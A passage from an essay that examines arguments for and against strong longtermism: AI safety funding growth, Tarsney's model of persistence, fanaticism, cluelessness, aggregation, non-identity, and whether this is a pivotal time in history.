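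That funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has since increased its spending more than thirtyfold. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, which relies partly on guesswork, also forecasts $350 million this year from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation.

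Suppose, pessimistically, that the good done by an extra dollar falls in proportion to the growth in annual spending. An increase from $30 million to $1 billion then divides the AI figures by about 33, leaving 30 billion, 30,000 or 3 lives per $100. Even 3 lives per $100 is 120 times what bed nets achieve. On the paper's own numbers, then, the growth in funding doesn't refute its argument. The restricted estimate would favour nets only if annual spending passed about $120 billion.

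Still, the advice that follows from the argument has changed. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill imagined what $1 billion of careful spending might do, and one funder now commits that much in a year. Coefficient Giving says it is limited mainly by staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. The 2021 paper describes Adam, a graduate choosing between AI safety and development economics, and Shivani, who has $10,000 to donate. The case is therefore stronger for Adam than for Shivani.

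Coefficient Giving hasn't moved its malaria money to AI safety either. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announces a total of $4.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations over three years, including $1 billion in 2026, about as much as AI safety gets. This would be a strange way to divide the money if the funder believed that another $100 did 120 times more good in AI safety. It may doubt that extra grants would achieve so much, or it may not want to base all its giving on one moral view.

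Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a minimal longtermism, which the standard arguments support, from an expansive one that would justify much larger investments in the long term. Evidence that the first billion dollars was well spent doesn't show that the fortieth would be. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes a further $40 billion a year that depends on two stock market listings. If all of it went to AI safety, the same pessimistic rule would lower the restricted estimate to about 0.075 lives per $100, only three times the figure for nets.

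## Can the far future be predicted, and should tiny chances count?

A persistent state can still end. If a donor helps humanity survive this century but a different disaster kills everyone in the year 5000, her gift has added three thousand years to human history, far fewer than the million in even the cautious estimates.

### How long a difference lasts

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney built a model to test how much this matters. In the model, a funder with $1 million can buy about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), or 333 lives, by spending it on public health in poor countries. She can instead spend it on preventing extinction, for example through research on new pathogens. This slightly raises the chance that civilisation will still exist in a thousand years, when Tarsney's far future begins.

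After that date, two kinds of event can cancel the difference she made. A later catastrophe may destroy the civilisation she helped to save. Or, if humanity would have died out without her, another intelligent species might have taken its place. Tarsney writes *r* for the expected number of such events per year. The chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−rt), so *r* works like a discount rate, even though he gives later well-being full weight.

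If humanity stays on Earth, the expected value of the extinction grant is roughly *p* × *v* ÷ *r*.

- *p* is how much $1 million raises the chance of surviving the next thousand years. Tarsney supposes that if everyone worked on nothing else for all that time, they could raise it by at least 1 percentage point. The grant hires ten people for a year, which is two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.
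- *v* is the value of civilisation per year, which he puts at 6 billion QALYs.

Multiplying the two gives 0.00012 QALYs for each year that the difference lasts. The difference would have to last about 83 million years to match the health grant, so *r* must be below 0.000000012 a year. Even if nothing went wrong until the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable in 500 million years, preventing extinction would do only six times as much good as the health grant.

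Space settlement changes the result because the population keeps growing. Tarsney assumes that settlers spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, and that the average star supports 300 million people. The volume they reach grows with the cube of time, so for much of the range a tenfold fall in *r* makes the extinction grant about ten thousand times more valuable. The extinction grant now does more good than the health grant if *r* is below 0.000135 a year, or one cancelling event every 7,400 years. The table shows how much good the extinction grant does as a multiple of the good the health grant does.

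| Cancelling events per year | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 47 million |

Tarsney deliberately set *p* very low to make the case harder for longtermists. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety is equivalent to 10⁻⁸ per $1 million, which is 500,000 times higher. With that figure, and assuming we survive the rest of the thousand years, the extinction grant wins even if humanity stays on Earth, as long as *r* is below about 0.006, or one event every 170 years. The grant's poor result in Tarsney's Earth-only case therefore depends heavily on his low value for *p*.

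The model also gives more support to preventing extinction than to reforming values or institutions. Later generations can undo a reform, or might have made it anyway, so *r* is probably higher for reforms.

Nobody knows the value of *r*, and Tarsney thinks it is a mistake to rely on a single best guess. Suppose you think there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle space and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is as low as one in a million. In the table, that future is worth 47 million health grants, so a one in a million chance of it is still worth 47 grants. If you also allow a one in a million chance that settlers will surround stars with computers running happy simulated minds, the figure rises above 100 billion.

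Preventing extinction therefore has the higher expected value, but nearly all of its advantage comes from futures that the funder considers very unlikely. In the simpler case, the chance both that space settlement goes this well and that her $1 million made the difference is 1 in 50 quintillion. One of Tarsney's referees thought the probability of the simulated minds might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make their contribution to the total negligible. Tarsney calls this overconfident but admits that he can't prove it. He concludes that longtermism passes his test for anyone willing to act on minuscule chances. Anyone else needs more optimistic estimates, which have little evidence behind them.

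### Should anyone act on tiny chances?

Greaves and MacAskill illustrate this problem, fanaticism, with a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die, so it is hard to believe that saving them would be wrong.

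Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed what it costs to refuse such gambles. Their argument uses a chain, here with invented numbers:

1. Start with a thousand lives saved for certain.
2. Cut the chance of success by 1 per cent and multiply the number of lives by ten. A 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people looks clearly better than saving 1,000 for certain.
3. Repeat the change. Each new gamble looks better than the one before.
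4. After about 2,750 steps, the chance is one in a trillion, and the number of lives has more than 2,700 digits.

If every step is an improvement, and "better than" carries along the chain, the last gamble is better than the sure thing.

You can deny that "better than" is transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Or you can say that at some step no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slightly smaller chance of winning it. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. A timid donor might turn down a 49.9 per cent chance of saving a trillion trillion people in favour of a 50 per cent chance of saving a billion. The natural way to be timid is to put a ceiling on how good an outcome can be. But then the importance of saving people depends on how close the universe already is to that ceiling, and so perhaps on how many happy people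 live in a galaxy we will never reach.

But the chain doesn't settle the original choice. The prize needs to grow by only about 1.3 per cent at each step to get from a thousand lives to a quintillion in 2,750 steps, and a cautious person could reasonably refuse some of those trades. Someone who valued rescues by the square root of the number saved would turn down the gamble at a quintillion lives and take it at anything above 10²⁷ lives. Beckstead and Thomas show only that it is hard to refuse *every* gamble of this kind, no matter how large the prize.

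Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that longtermism needs such extreme odds. Nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bike ride, where the risk of death is about one in a million. They estimate that a society spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the cyclist's risk. A donor who gives $10,000 lowers it by only 1 in 10 billion, and they accept that few everyday decisions depend on odds that small. They trust our intuitions about society's choice more than those about the donor's, because people handle very small probabilities badly.

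Society's odds seem the better guide. If 100,000 donors each refused to give $10,000 because their own share of the chance was too small, together they would turn down a reasonable $1 billion bet. But this defence depends on the estimate of what $1 billion can do. On Tarsney's deliberately low figure, it lowers the risk by 1 in 50 billion, which gives society worse odds than the lone donor has on the original estimate.

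For a donor who is cautious in the square-root way, the best choice depends heavily on how many future people there will be. Her $10,000 would save 2.5 people through bed nets, which she scores at about 1.6, the square root of 2.5. With 10²⁴ future people, giving to AI safety scores 100, so she switches to it. With 10¹⁸ it scores 0.1, and with 10¹⁴ only 0.001, so in both cases she stays with bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill would again object that her caution is about the good she does herself rather than how well the world goes.

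Tarsney has developed a view that sometimes permits people to ignore small chances, but less often when they are very unsure how much good and bad the world will contain regardless of what they do. He thinks we are so unsure of this that even people who dislike fanaticism probably have to prioritize reducing existential risk when doing so has the higher expected value. He adds that other reasonable estimates could reverse this conclusion.

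### Are invented numbers evidence?

All these odds are guesses, and Masrani (2020) thinks that disqualifies them. He was criticising the 2019 draft, in which Shivani can spend $10,000 to save about 3 lives with bed nets, 100 by helping to prevent a repressive world government, or 100,000 through AI safety. GiveWell based the figure for nets on careful measurement. Masrani says Greaves and MacAskill made up the other two, and that putting all three into the same equation doesn't turn guesses into knowledge. He calls the argument unfalsifiable because its defenders can always adjust the numbers. Someone could even invent a class of "super x-risks" with bigger numbers and use it to divert money from AI safety.

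Masrani also argues that the expected size of the future is undefined because there are infinitely many possible futures, including one in which somebody shouts "1", one in which somebody shouts "2", and so on. If you line up infinitely many black and white balls, you can make the share of black ones look like a half or two-thirds by changing the order. But the same argument would apply to next year, which also has infinitely many possible versions, and Masrani is content to estimate how many lives bed nets will save. An infinite list of possibilities causes no trouble when the probabilities add up to 1, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do in any order.

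The complaint about invented numbers is harder to answer. Greaves and MacAskill have "some sympathy" with it, but reply that some guesses are more reasonable than others. They describe a sceptic who expects 10¹⁴ future people, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 per cent, and thinks $1 billion would remove 0.001 per cent of that risk. By her estimates, spending on AI safety saves 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bed nets do. They call this combination of estimates unreasonable.

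A sceptic can make a weaker assumption, however. Even if she accepts the same population and their 0.1 per cent risk, bed nets are still the better use of $1 billion if that sum would remove less than one part in 400,000 of the risk, and no data rule that out.

Donors can't avoid guessing, since one who chooses mosquito nets is in effect betting that the alternative does less good. But a guess based on little evidence should carry less weight. In discussing attempts to improve moral values, Greaves and Tarsney suggest starting from a fairly confident belief that any one choice barely affects humanity's long-term prospects, and letting shaky estimates change that belief only slightly. The same approach would lower the estimates for AI safety, though Greaves and Tarsney don't say by how much.

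Some people dislike unknown odds. They would rather bet on an urn that they know holds 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. For the same reason, they may prefer to fund bed nets, whose odds are better known. Greaves and MacAskill think this aversion is irrational. They add that an altruist who has it should care how uncertain the world's prospects are. Those prospects are already very uncertain, and preparing for pandemics doesn't obviously make them more so.

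### Not knowing which way the effects point

The doubts so far concern how much good a longtermist can do, but she may also be unable to tell whether she is doing good or harm.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes simple from complex sources of this problem. As a simple case, suppose you drive to the shops and hold up another car for a few seconds. The driver gets home slightly later and conceives a different child, and centuries later the world contains different people, perhaps including a tyrant. But staying at home could just as easily have led to a tyrant. The philosopher James Lenman thought that such effects undermine any attempt to judge actions by their consequences. Greaves replies that in simple cases we have no more reason to expect the unforeseen effects to be good than bad, so they cancel in expectation and we can base our decision on the effects we do foresee.

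In complex cases we have reasons on both sides that we can't weigh against each other. Saving children from malaria may help a country's economy grow, but it may also let the government neglect its duties, as Deaton feared. Either effect could matter for generations.

If two options are equally good because their unknown effects cancel out, saving one extra life should decide between them. In a complex case, an extra life would not settle the choice, because the uncertainty is much larger than one life. A discussion note in the same journal, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), rejects this distinction and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

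In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) asks what this means for effective altruists. He uses the maximality rule, which applies when the evidence supports a range of probabilities. The rule lets you choose an option unless some alternative is better on every set of probabilities in the range. Suppose you can give to bed nets or to Make-A-Wish, which grants the wishes of sick children. Suppose also, with invented figures, that once all the long-run effects are counted, nets do between 40 units less good and 100 units more, depending on which reasonable probabilities you use. The rule then lets you fund either one, which is awkward for a movement that ranks charities.

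The obvious response is to make a best guess about each effect, add the guesses up and act on the total. Lewis (2023) notes in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that Greaves allows this might ultimately be correct, while Mogensen calls it naive. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues for suspending judgement instead. On that view, we may have no reason to consider most interventions good, bad or even neutral for the far future.

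Greaves and MacAskill answer that funding AI safety, unlike a trip to the shops, is intended to affect the far future. They think it too pessimistic to say that such funding is no more likely to succeed than to make things worse.

Greaves and MacAskill also consider unawareness, the problem that the most important considerations may never have occurred to us. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have backed the violent spread of Christianity and never thought of promoting science. Greaves and MacAskill treat this much like any other missing information. The decision-maker can add a catch-all possibility for everything she hasn't thought of and act on the estimates she has. They also consider imprecise probabilities, which use a range instead of a single best guess. They don't think any reasonable range for AI safety would include a figure as low as 0.001 lives per $100, though they are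 less sure of this than they are about single best guesses.

These replies work against simple cluelessness but not complex cluelessness. A figure of 0.001 lives is small but positive, whereas a donor facing complex cluelessness isn't sure the figure is positive. If AI safety work backfires badly enough under even one reasonable set of probabilities, the maximality rule lets her give to bed nets instead. Greaves and MacAskill need to show that no reasonable set has this result, but they mostly assert it.

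The catch-all has a similar problem, which Anthony DiGiovanni and others pointed out in 2025. To use it, you must put a value on possibilities you have never imagined, and the medieval longtermist's estimate of that value would have been worthless. Greaves and MacAskill kept the reply in the version they published that year.

The long-run effects of bed nets are obscure too, so this doesn't help their defenders much. In 2025 Sylvester Kollin and colleagues proposed bracketing as a solution, in which you set aside the effects you are clueless about and compare your options on the rest. That would probably favour nets, since a donor can at least assess the lives nets save this decade. But you can divide up an action's consequences in many ways, and different divisions can favour different actions.

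### How many decisions does longtermism cover?

Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, argues that these doubts leave longtermism true of a few choices but doubtful for most. He is criticising the broader 2019 version of the thesis, particularly the idea that long-run effects far outweigh everything else.

His example of a decision where the claim may hold is the Space Guard Survey, which the US Congress funded in the 1990s. For $70 million it has mapped about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Thorstad puts the cost at about $7 per future life saved, even if we expect only 10¹³ future people. His own inputs give a much higher figure:

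- An asteroid of this size hits the Earth once in 6,000 centuries.
- The chance that an undetected one would kill everyone is one in a million.
- So the expected loss per century is 10¹³ ÷ 6,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 1,700 lives.
- $70 million ÷ 1,700 is roughly $42,000 a life, about ten times the cost with nets.

The survey matches nets at about 10¹⁴ future people and is far better at 10¹⁸. It can still serve as his example, but only for someone who expects more future people than his most cautious estimate.

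The survey is unusual because scientists understand asteroids well and extinction is permanent. Most actions have weaker long-term effects. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. In both Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences on standard economic measures between the most and least affected areas half a century after American bombing. Some events do have lasting effects. For example, there is evidence that the slave trade lowered trust in the African regions it hit hardest. But even lasting effects can be hard to judge, and we still can't say whether the Roman sack of Carthage made the world better or worse.

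Beckstead suggested that the long-run benefits of preventing childhood blindness might be greater than the benefit to the children themselves. Thorstad doubts this, because a child who keeps her sight may grow up to fight climate change or to become one of the world's biggest polluters, and we have little evidence about which is likelier. Even if treating a particular seventeen children on particular days would change history for the better, no donor could work out which children and which days, so in any useful sense donors don't have that option.

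Much of this does not apply to the narrower thesis of 2021, but it still matters for how much longtermism should influence ordinary life. According to Greaves and Tarsney, the standard argument supports only minimal longtermism, the view that philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should put much more into preventing catastrophes from new technology. Expansive longtermists also believe that many other kinds of work would greatly improve the far future, and that far-future effects matter most in nearly every choice anyone makes. They think this would still be true even if more than half of the world's income went to the cause.

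There is an argument for the claim about nearly every choice, absurd as it sounds. A nutritious breakfast makes you slightly more productive, which slightly raises economic growth, which probably affects the far future for better or worse. If 10³⁰ lives are at stake, even that tiny effect could outweigh the pleasure of a nicer breakfast. Greaves and Tarsney find this argument suggestive but inconclusive. The example is also a clear case of complex cluelessness, since they see arguments both for and against the view that faster growth helps the far future.

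They also estimate how much the world should spend on preventing catastrophe, assuming that the good done by an extra dollar falls in proportion to what we already spend, both on prevention and on ordinary consumption. The world now spends about 0.001 per cent of its income on prevention. The poorest people live on about $500 a year, and giving everyone that much would take 4 per cent of world income.

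- If an extra dollar for prevention does 10 times as much good as a dollar for the poorest, prevention should get 0.01 per cent of world income for every 4 per cent that goes on consumption. That works out at about 0.25 per cent of the total.
- If it does 10,000 times as much good, the ratio is 10 to 4, and prevention should get 71 per cent.

Greaves and Tarsney have met both minimal and expansive longtermists. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as bed nets. If bed nets do about as much good as cash for the poorest, this estimate implies that it would be best to spend half of world income on prevention. Greaves and MacAskill's examples may establish only minimal longtermism, but even their most cautious population figure points to something much closer to expansive longtermism.

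Greaves and Tarsney imagine a society that took this as far as possible, with most people working to prevent disasters and living on rice and beans. They doubt it could last, because people would burn out or rebel. They think it somewhat more likely that money spent directly on prevention would soon stop achieving much, and that the rest would be best spent on education, good government and prosperity, which also help people alive now.

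## From what is best to what we must do

Suppose AI safety really does far more good, in expectation, than bed nets. It doesn't follow that a donor who buys nets does anything wrong. Most people think morality leaves us some freedom to do less than the best, and that side constraints sometimes forbid the best. So Greaves and MacAskill need a further argument for deontic strong longtermism, the claim that in our most important decisions we ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future. They call it the stakes-sensitivity argument:

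1. When a great deal of good is at stake, no serious side constraint applies and the personal cost is comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option.
2. In our most important decisions today, all three conditions hold.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose a near-best option.

According to the axiological thesis, near-best options are also near-best for the far future, and the deontic thesis follows.

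Greaves and MacAskill want to persuade people who reject consequentialism, so they concede a lot in their first premise. It can be true even if a parent may always save her own child and torture is always wrong, whatever the stakes. They claim only that lesser considerations give way when enough is at stake. Kant thought you must not lie even to save a friend's life, and critics have long objected that he ignored the stakes. In wartime, people plausibly lose their usual freedom to enjoy luxuries, live with their families and even stay out of danger.

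Greaves and MacAskill note that the premise is close to Singer's moderate principle. But Singer asks us to prevent something very bad, while they ask us to pick a near-best option from several good ones. A donor who spends $4,000 on bed nets has arguably met Singer's demand with that money, but not Greaves and MacAskill's.

The second premise is most plausible for someone who has already decided how much to give. Switching her $4,000 from nets to AI safety requires little sacrifice from her and violates nobody's rights. The argument might cover only decisions about charity and other altruistic work. Wilkinson notes in *How to neglect the long term* that in those decisions it doesn't clash with common non-consequentialist principles. It is harder to say how much she should give in total. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if morality limits the sacrifice it can demand, hardly anyone in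 a rich country is near that limit. Nor would ordinary self-concern reduce the demand much. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Mogensen, we would have to count our own lives a hundred million times as heavily as future ones to put ourselves first.

Greaves and MacAskill claim that the stakes are high enough to support a duty "at least" on their main and low estimates of 10²⁴ and 10¹⁸ future people. Someone who accepts only their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ therefore has less reason to accept the duty than to accept the claim about what is best.

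### Adding up small claims

Some philosophers reject the first premise because they refuse to add up small claims. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it, but doing so will make the passengers late. She must stop it however many passengers there are. With enough of them, the delays might add up to a greater loss than one death, but no passenger suffers the total, and it seems disrespectful to the man to weigh his life against their combined delays.

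Longtermism has a similar structure. Suppose $4,000 can either save a particular child, who will die of malaria without a net, or go to AI safety. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, with the restricted estimate, the options look like this:

| | Save the child | Fund AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| People who stand to gain | 1 | 100 trillion |
| Rise in each one's chance of a good life | almost 100 per cent | 1 in 25 billion |
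| Expected lives saved | 1 | 4,000 |
| Chance of saving anybody | almost 100 per cent | 1 in 25 billion |

Adding up the claims favors AI safety by 4,000 to 1, but comparing them one at a time favors the child, whose claim is about 25 billion times stronger than anyone else's. That second ratio would be the same if the future population were a million times larger.

Many opponents of aggregation allow a little of it. They would save ten people from paralysis rather than one from death, because paralysis is serious enough to compete with death. Curran tests whether a claim can compete by asking whether a person could permissibly refuse to bear that harm to save someone else. If Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a dangerous road, he must cross, despite a tiny risk of dying. The risk in the table is far smaller than Harry's, and by the figure Greaves and MacAskill use for cycling,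 it equals the danger of cycling a little over two metres. Nobody may let a child die to avoid that risk, so on this test the future claims don't count at all.

A longtermist could object that Curran is comparing the wrong claims. If 100 trillion people each ran a separate risk, the gift would almost certainly save about 4,000 of them, each of whom would otherwise have lost as much as the child. Curran accepts this for separate risks. But an AI catastrophe would strike everybody or nobody, so the gift could not save just 4,000 people. The donor can't tell the child's parents that 4,000 others would have died, because she is almost certain that nobody else would have. Curran concludes that we must help the child rather than fund AI safety.

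Greaves and MacAskill think this proves too much. They give the examples of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, and of people deciding whether to vote, join an important protest, or cut their carbon emissions. Each of these acts improves any other person's prospects by a tiny amount. Yet at least some of them are duties, and the natural explanation is that the tiny amounts add up.

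In a footnote, they admit that none of the examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, a point they credit to an anonymous referee. They don't answer this objection, and it is serious. Suppose the voter passes a drowning child on her way to the polling station, just before it closes. Almost everyone would tell her to save the child, even if she missed the vote. The soldier is the best of the examples, since he risks his life for people who each gain very little from his fighting, but he is risking his own life, not someone else's.

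Curran's view has its own trouble with ordinary cases. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she imagines a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing a city of ten million people. A government can make the city safe, which saves 5,000 lives in expectation, or pay to cure one dying man, Donald. The people in the city share a single risk, so her method favours Donald. She agrees that this is hard to accept and offers two replies:

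- A government that protects many cities from many disasters can be almost certain of saving somebody, even though each project will probably save nobody. But this doesn't help a programme with only a 70 per cent chance of saving lives, and it lets a useless project shelter inside a good programme.
- Protection against volcanoes works, and over a long enough period there will probably be an eruption. With AI, we don't know whether our efforts will work at all. This reply seems to let in a reliable system for deflecting asteroids, which is a typical longtermist project.

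In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen also rejects the first premise, but he doesn't rely on small chances. He uses the case of Jones, who is getting painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for an hour. Mogensen argues that with enough viewers, leaving Jones there produces the better outcome, but we are still permitted to save him. This is a direct counterexample to the premise, because a rescue would demand little of the rescuer and leaving Jones would break no side constraint. But Mogensen thinks a small chance of survival is different from an hour of football. Otherwise, we would have to treat one dying patient instead of vaccinating a whole population against the same disease, even if the vaccine would save billions.

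Curran's argument also depends on how much people can change the odds. A net lowers a child's risk of dying by only one in several hundred. A worldwide effort that cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 5 per cent to 4 per cent would improve everyone's chances by one in a hundred, which is more than a net does for a child. If we look at each person's chances, the individual claims for the AI effort are then stronger than those for nets. Her objection is therefore much stronger against a lone donor than against an effort on that scale, if one is possible. Curran allows that her conclusion may count against the refusal to aggregate, and suspects that no consistent theory can support both saving the man on the track and guarding against catastrophes.

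### People who would not otherwise exist

Curran assumes that future people have the same kind of claim on us as people alive today. The non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous, puts that in doubt. A policy that changes history also changes who is born. If we choose the worse policy, the people who live under it can't say we made them worse off, because they would never have existed under the better one.

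Mogensen uses the example of Hiroko, who has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. He assumes that blindness lowers well-being and agrees that waiting would be better, but denies that she has to wait:

1. If her only choice were between having a blind child and having no child, she could permissibly have the blind child.
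2. If her only choice were between having a sighted child and having no child, she could permissibly have no child.
3. So anyone who thinks she may not have the blind child instead of the sighted one owes us an explanation.

The third step doesn't strictly follow from the first two. You may break a lunch date to attempt a dangerous rescue, and you may stay at home playing video games instead of attempting the rescue, but you may not break the lunch date to play video games. Mogensen knows this, and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. He adds that if Hiroko may choose the worse option once, she may presumably do so any number of times, so an enormous total at stake doesn't by itself create the duty.

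The lunch date also suggests an explanation. Saving a life at great risk to yourself can justify breaking a promise, even though morality doesn't require you to take that risk. Mogensen suggests that, in the same way, the happiness of a new person can justify burdens on other people, though nobody is required to create that person. He adds that a life of suffering is different, since most of us think we have a duty not to create one.

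This view would sharply narrow the longtermist's duty. We might still have to prevent a dictatorship so cruel that its subjects' lives weren't worth living. But we would have no duty to replace a good future with a better one, or to prevent extinction for the sake of people not yet conceived. Any duty to prevent extinction would depend on the benefit to people alive now. Counting only those people, Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that bed nets do more good than work on AI safety.

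Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of climate change. Governments clearly ought to act on it, but almost all the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If non-identity removed our duties to them, concern for people's welfare might give us no duty to act.

Someone who shares Mogensen's view can answer part of this. Governments also owe something to children born this year, who will be 74 in 2100. If warming made some future lives not worth living, that would create a duty too. But neither answer explains what is wrong with leaving the people of 2300 much poorer than they might have been, though still glad to be alive. On Mogensen's view, sparing them would be better and could justify a carbon tax, but it would also be permissible to do nothing, which is very hard to believe.

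The climate reply therefore refutes the claim that we owe nothing to people whose existence depends on our choices, but it doesn't show that what we owe them grows in proportion to their number. A government can do its duty on climate change without choosing anything close to the best option for the next million years.

### Caring more about the present

Another way to resist the duty is to say that we may care less about people in the far future. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, agrees with longtermists that time itself makes no difference. If the universe froze tonight for a thousand years and nobody noticed, you would have just as much reason to buy your partner a present for their birthday tomorrow. He also thinks that kinship, gratitude and friendship are not enough to defeat the duty. They give us reason to care more about some people than about strangers, but we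 ought to care a good deal about strangers, and a quadrillion strangers would still outweigh almost anything.

Riedener's alternative starts from how little we know about life in a million years. People might merge with their friends, or enjoy performances in which magnets move around them. He compares someone who works for such goods to Leah, a Zen teacher who finds meditation tedious. Her life is inauthentic because she doesn't appreciate what she has built it around, and we can't properly appreciate goods we can't imagine. He also thinks helping the far future adds much less meaning to our lives than helping people now. He concludes that we should do much more for the far future than we do, but that we often ought to act for our contemporaries even when longtermist work would do more good.

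This applies more to the promise of unimaginable joys than to the threat of disaster. We can easily understand why it would be bad for people in a million years to be in agony, or for an AI to kill everyone this century. It is also odd to give so much weight to the authenticity of a donor's life when other people's lives are at stake.

The philosopher Charlotte Unruh goes further and denies that we have any general duty to make things go best. On this view, the duty to help others is imperfect. You must help often enough, but you may choose whom to help, even when another choice would do more good at little cost to you. Giving to the far future is one of many ways to fulfil that duty.

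Richard Yetter Chappell, who wrote the utilitarianism textbook with MacAskill, quotes and answers Unruh in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*. He imagines that you have your finger on a button that will send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person. He says it would be indecent to refuse to press it because you prefer to support music. If a second button supports the arts and only one of the two buttons will work, some people may think you could choose the arts. But if the first button prevents a genocide, you must press that one.

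These are good examples against complete freedom to choose whom we help, but they don't answer Curran's objection, because the people in them will die unless somebody presses the button. Chappell also argues that good people want to do more than their duty, so the "ought" in longtermism can be the kind that guides a morally ambitious person. That makes the conclusion easier to accept, but it also means a donor who chooses nets may have done nothing wrong.

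A person can reject the duty to do what is best and still think we owe future people a lot. Unruh argues in *On our special relationship with future generations* that we have special responsibilities to them because we bring them into existence. Floris (2026) holds in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* that even people in the distant future have a moral status today, as "expected persons".

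### Atrocities for the long-term good

If the future matters this much, it may seem to excuse terrible acts today. Lundgren and Kudlek (2024), in *What we owe (to) the present*, argue that strong longtermism makes it permissible, and perhaps obligatory, to harm people alive now. The stakes-sensitivity argument doesn't imply this, because it applies only where no serious side constraint does, but it doesn't rule out such harm either. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether strong longtermism justifies the guillotine if the French Revolution helped to make the world more liberal and democratic, and they give two reasons for saying no.

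Greaves and MacAskill's first reason is that constraints this serious are absolute or nearly so, or at least that it takes more than expected good to override them. But a constraint that is only nearly absolute could be overridden when the numbers are this large. Suppose that killing one innocent person would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. On the restricted estimate, that saves 100 million lives in expectation, and many deontologists would permit one killing to save 100 million people for certain. To forbid the killing when the lives saved are only expected, Greaves and MacAskill have to say that expected lives don't count in the same way as lives we can be confident of saving. That is close to what Curran says on behalf of the child with malaria. They can reply that harming someone needs a stronger justification than choosing whom to help, as most deontologists believe,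 but they don't explain in the footnote why expected good should be enough to justify choosing whom to help and not enough to justify harm.

Their second reason is that we can almost always get a similar long-term benefit without the atrocity. France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. This is probably true, and it is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims there is no other way. But it only describes what usually happens, so it doesn't settle what to do in the rare case where there is no alternative, and revolutionaries tend to believe they are in that case.

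The argument therefore has to depend mainly on the first reason, which covers only the gravest wrongs. Greaves and MacAskill don't say how firmly lesser rules, such as the ban on fraud, hold when the future is at stake. The collapse of FTX would later put that ban to the test.

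## Is this an unusually decisive time?

A donor who accepts longtermism still has to decide when to spend her money. Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", a dangerous few centuries that humanity must survive before it can spread through the galaxy. If he was right, she has a good reason to spend now. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that the claim is probably false, at least as he interprets it, and that altruists should generally save. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the post the paper is based on, guessed that many longtermists he knew would put the chance that the claim is true above 30 per cent.

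Two views of history support Parfit. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought we live in a time of perils, when we have the technology to destroy ourselves but lack the wisdom to control it. He thought the danger would pass if we lasted long enough. MacAskill associates the second view, that value lock-in is close, with Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect lock-in to come with the first superintelligent AI.

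### Spending and saving

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly then instead of investing it. Investing includes recruiting more altruists as well as buying shares. Influence in this sense depends on knowledge as well as opportunity, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of history, but had no way of knowing it, was not influential.

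The case for saving starts with compound interest. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, a fund grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, so $10,000 becomes about $170 million. If the return beats world economic growth by one percentage point, the fund's share of the world economy grows sevenfold. A civilisation that may last billions of years loses almost nothing if its donors wait two centuries. Spending now therefore makes sense only if today's opportunities are far better than later ones.

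### A one in a million trillion chance

MacAskill first argues that, before looking at any evidence, we should think it very unlikely that we live at an unusually decisive time. He says you should start by treating yourself as a random member of the population. The chance that you are one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland, for example, is 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that you are among the million most influential is 10⁶ ÷ 10²⁴, or one in a million trillion. If only 100 trillion are to come, the chance is one in 100 million.

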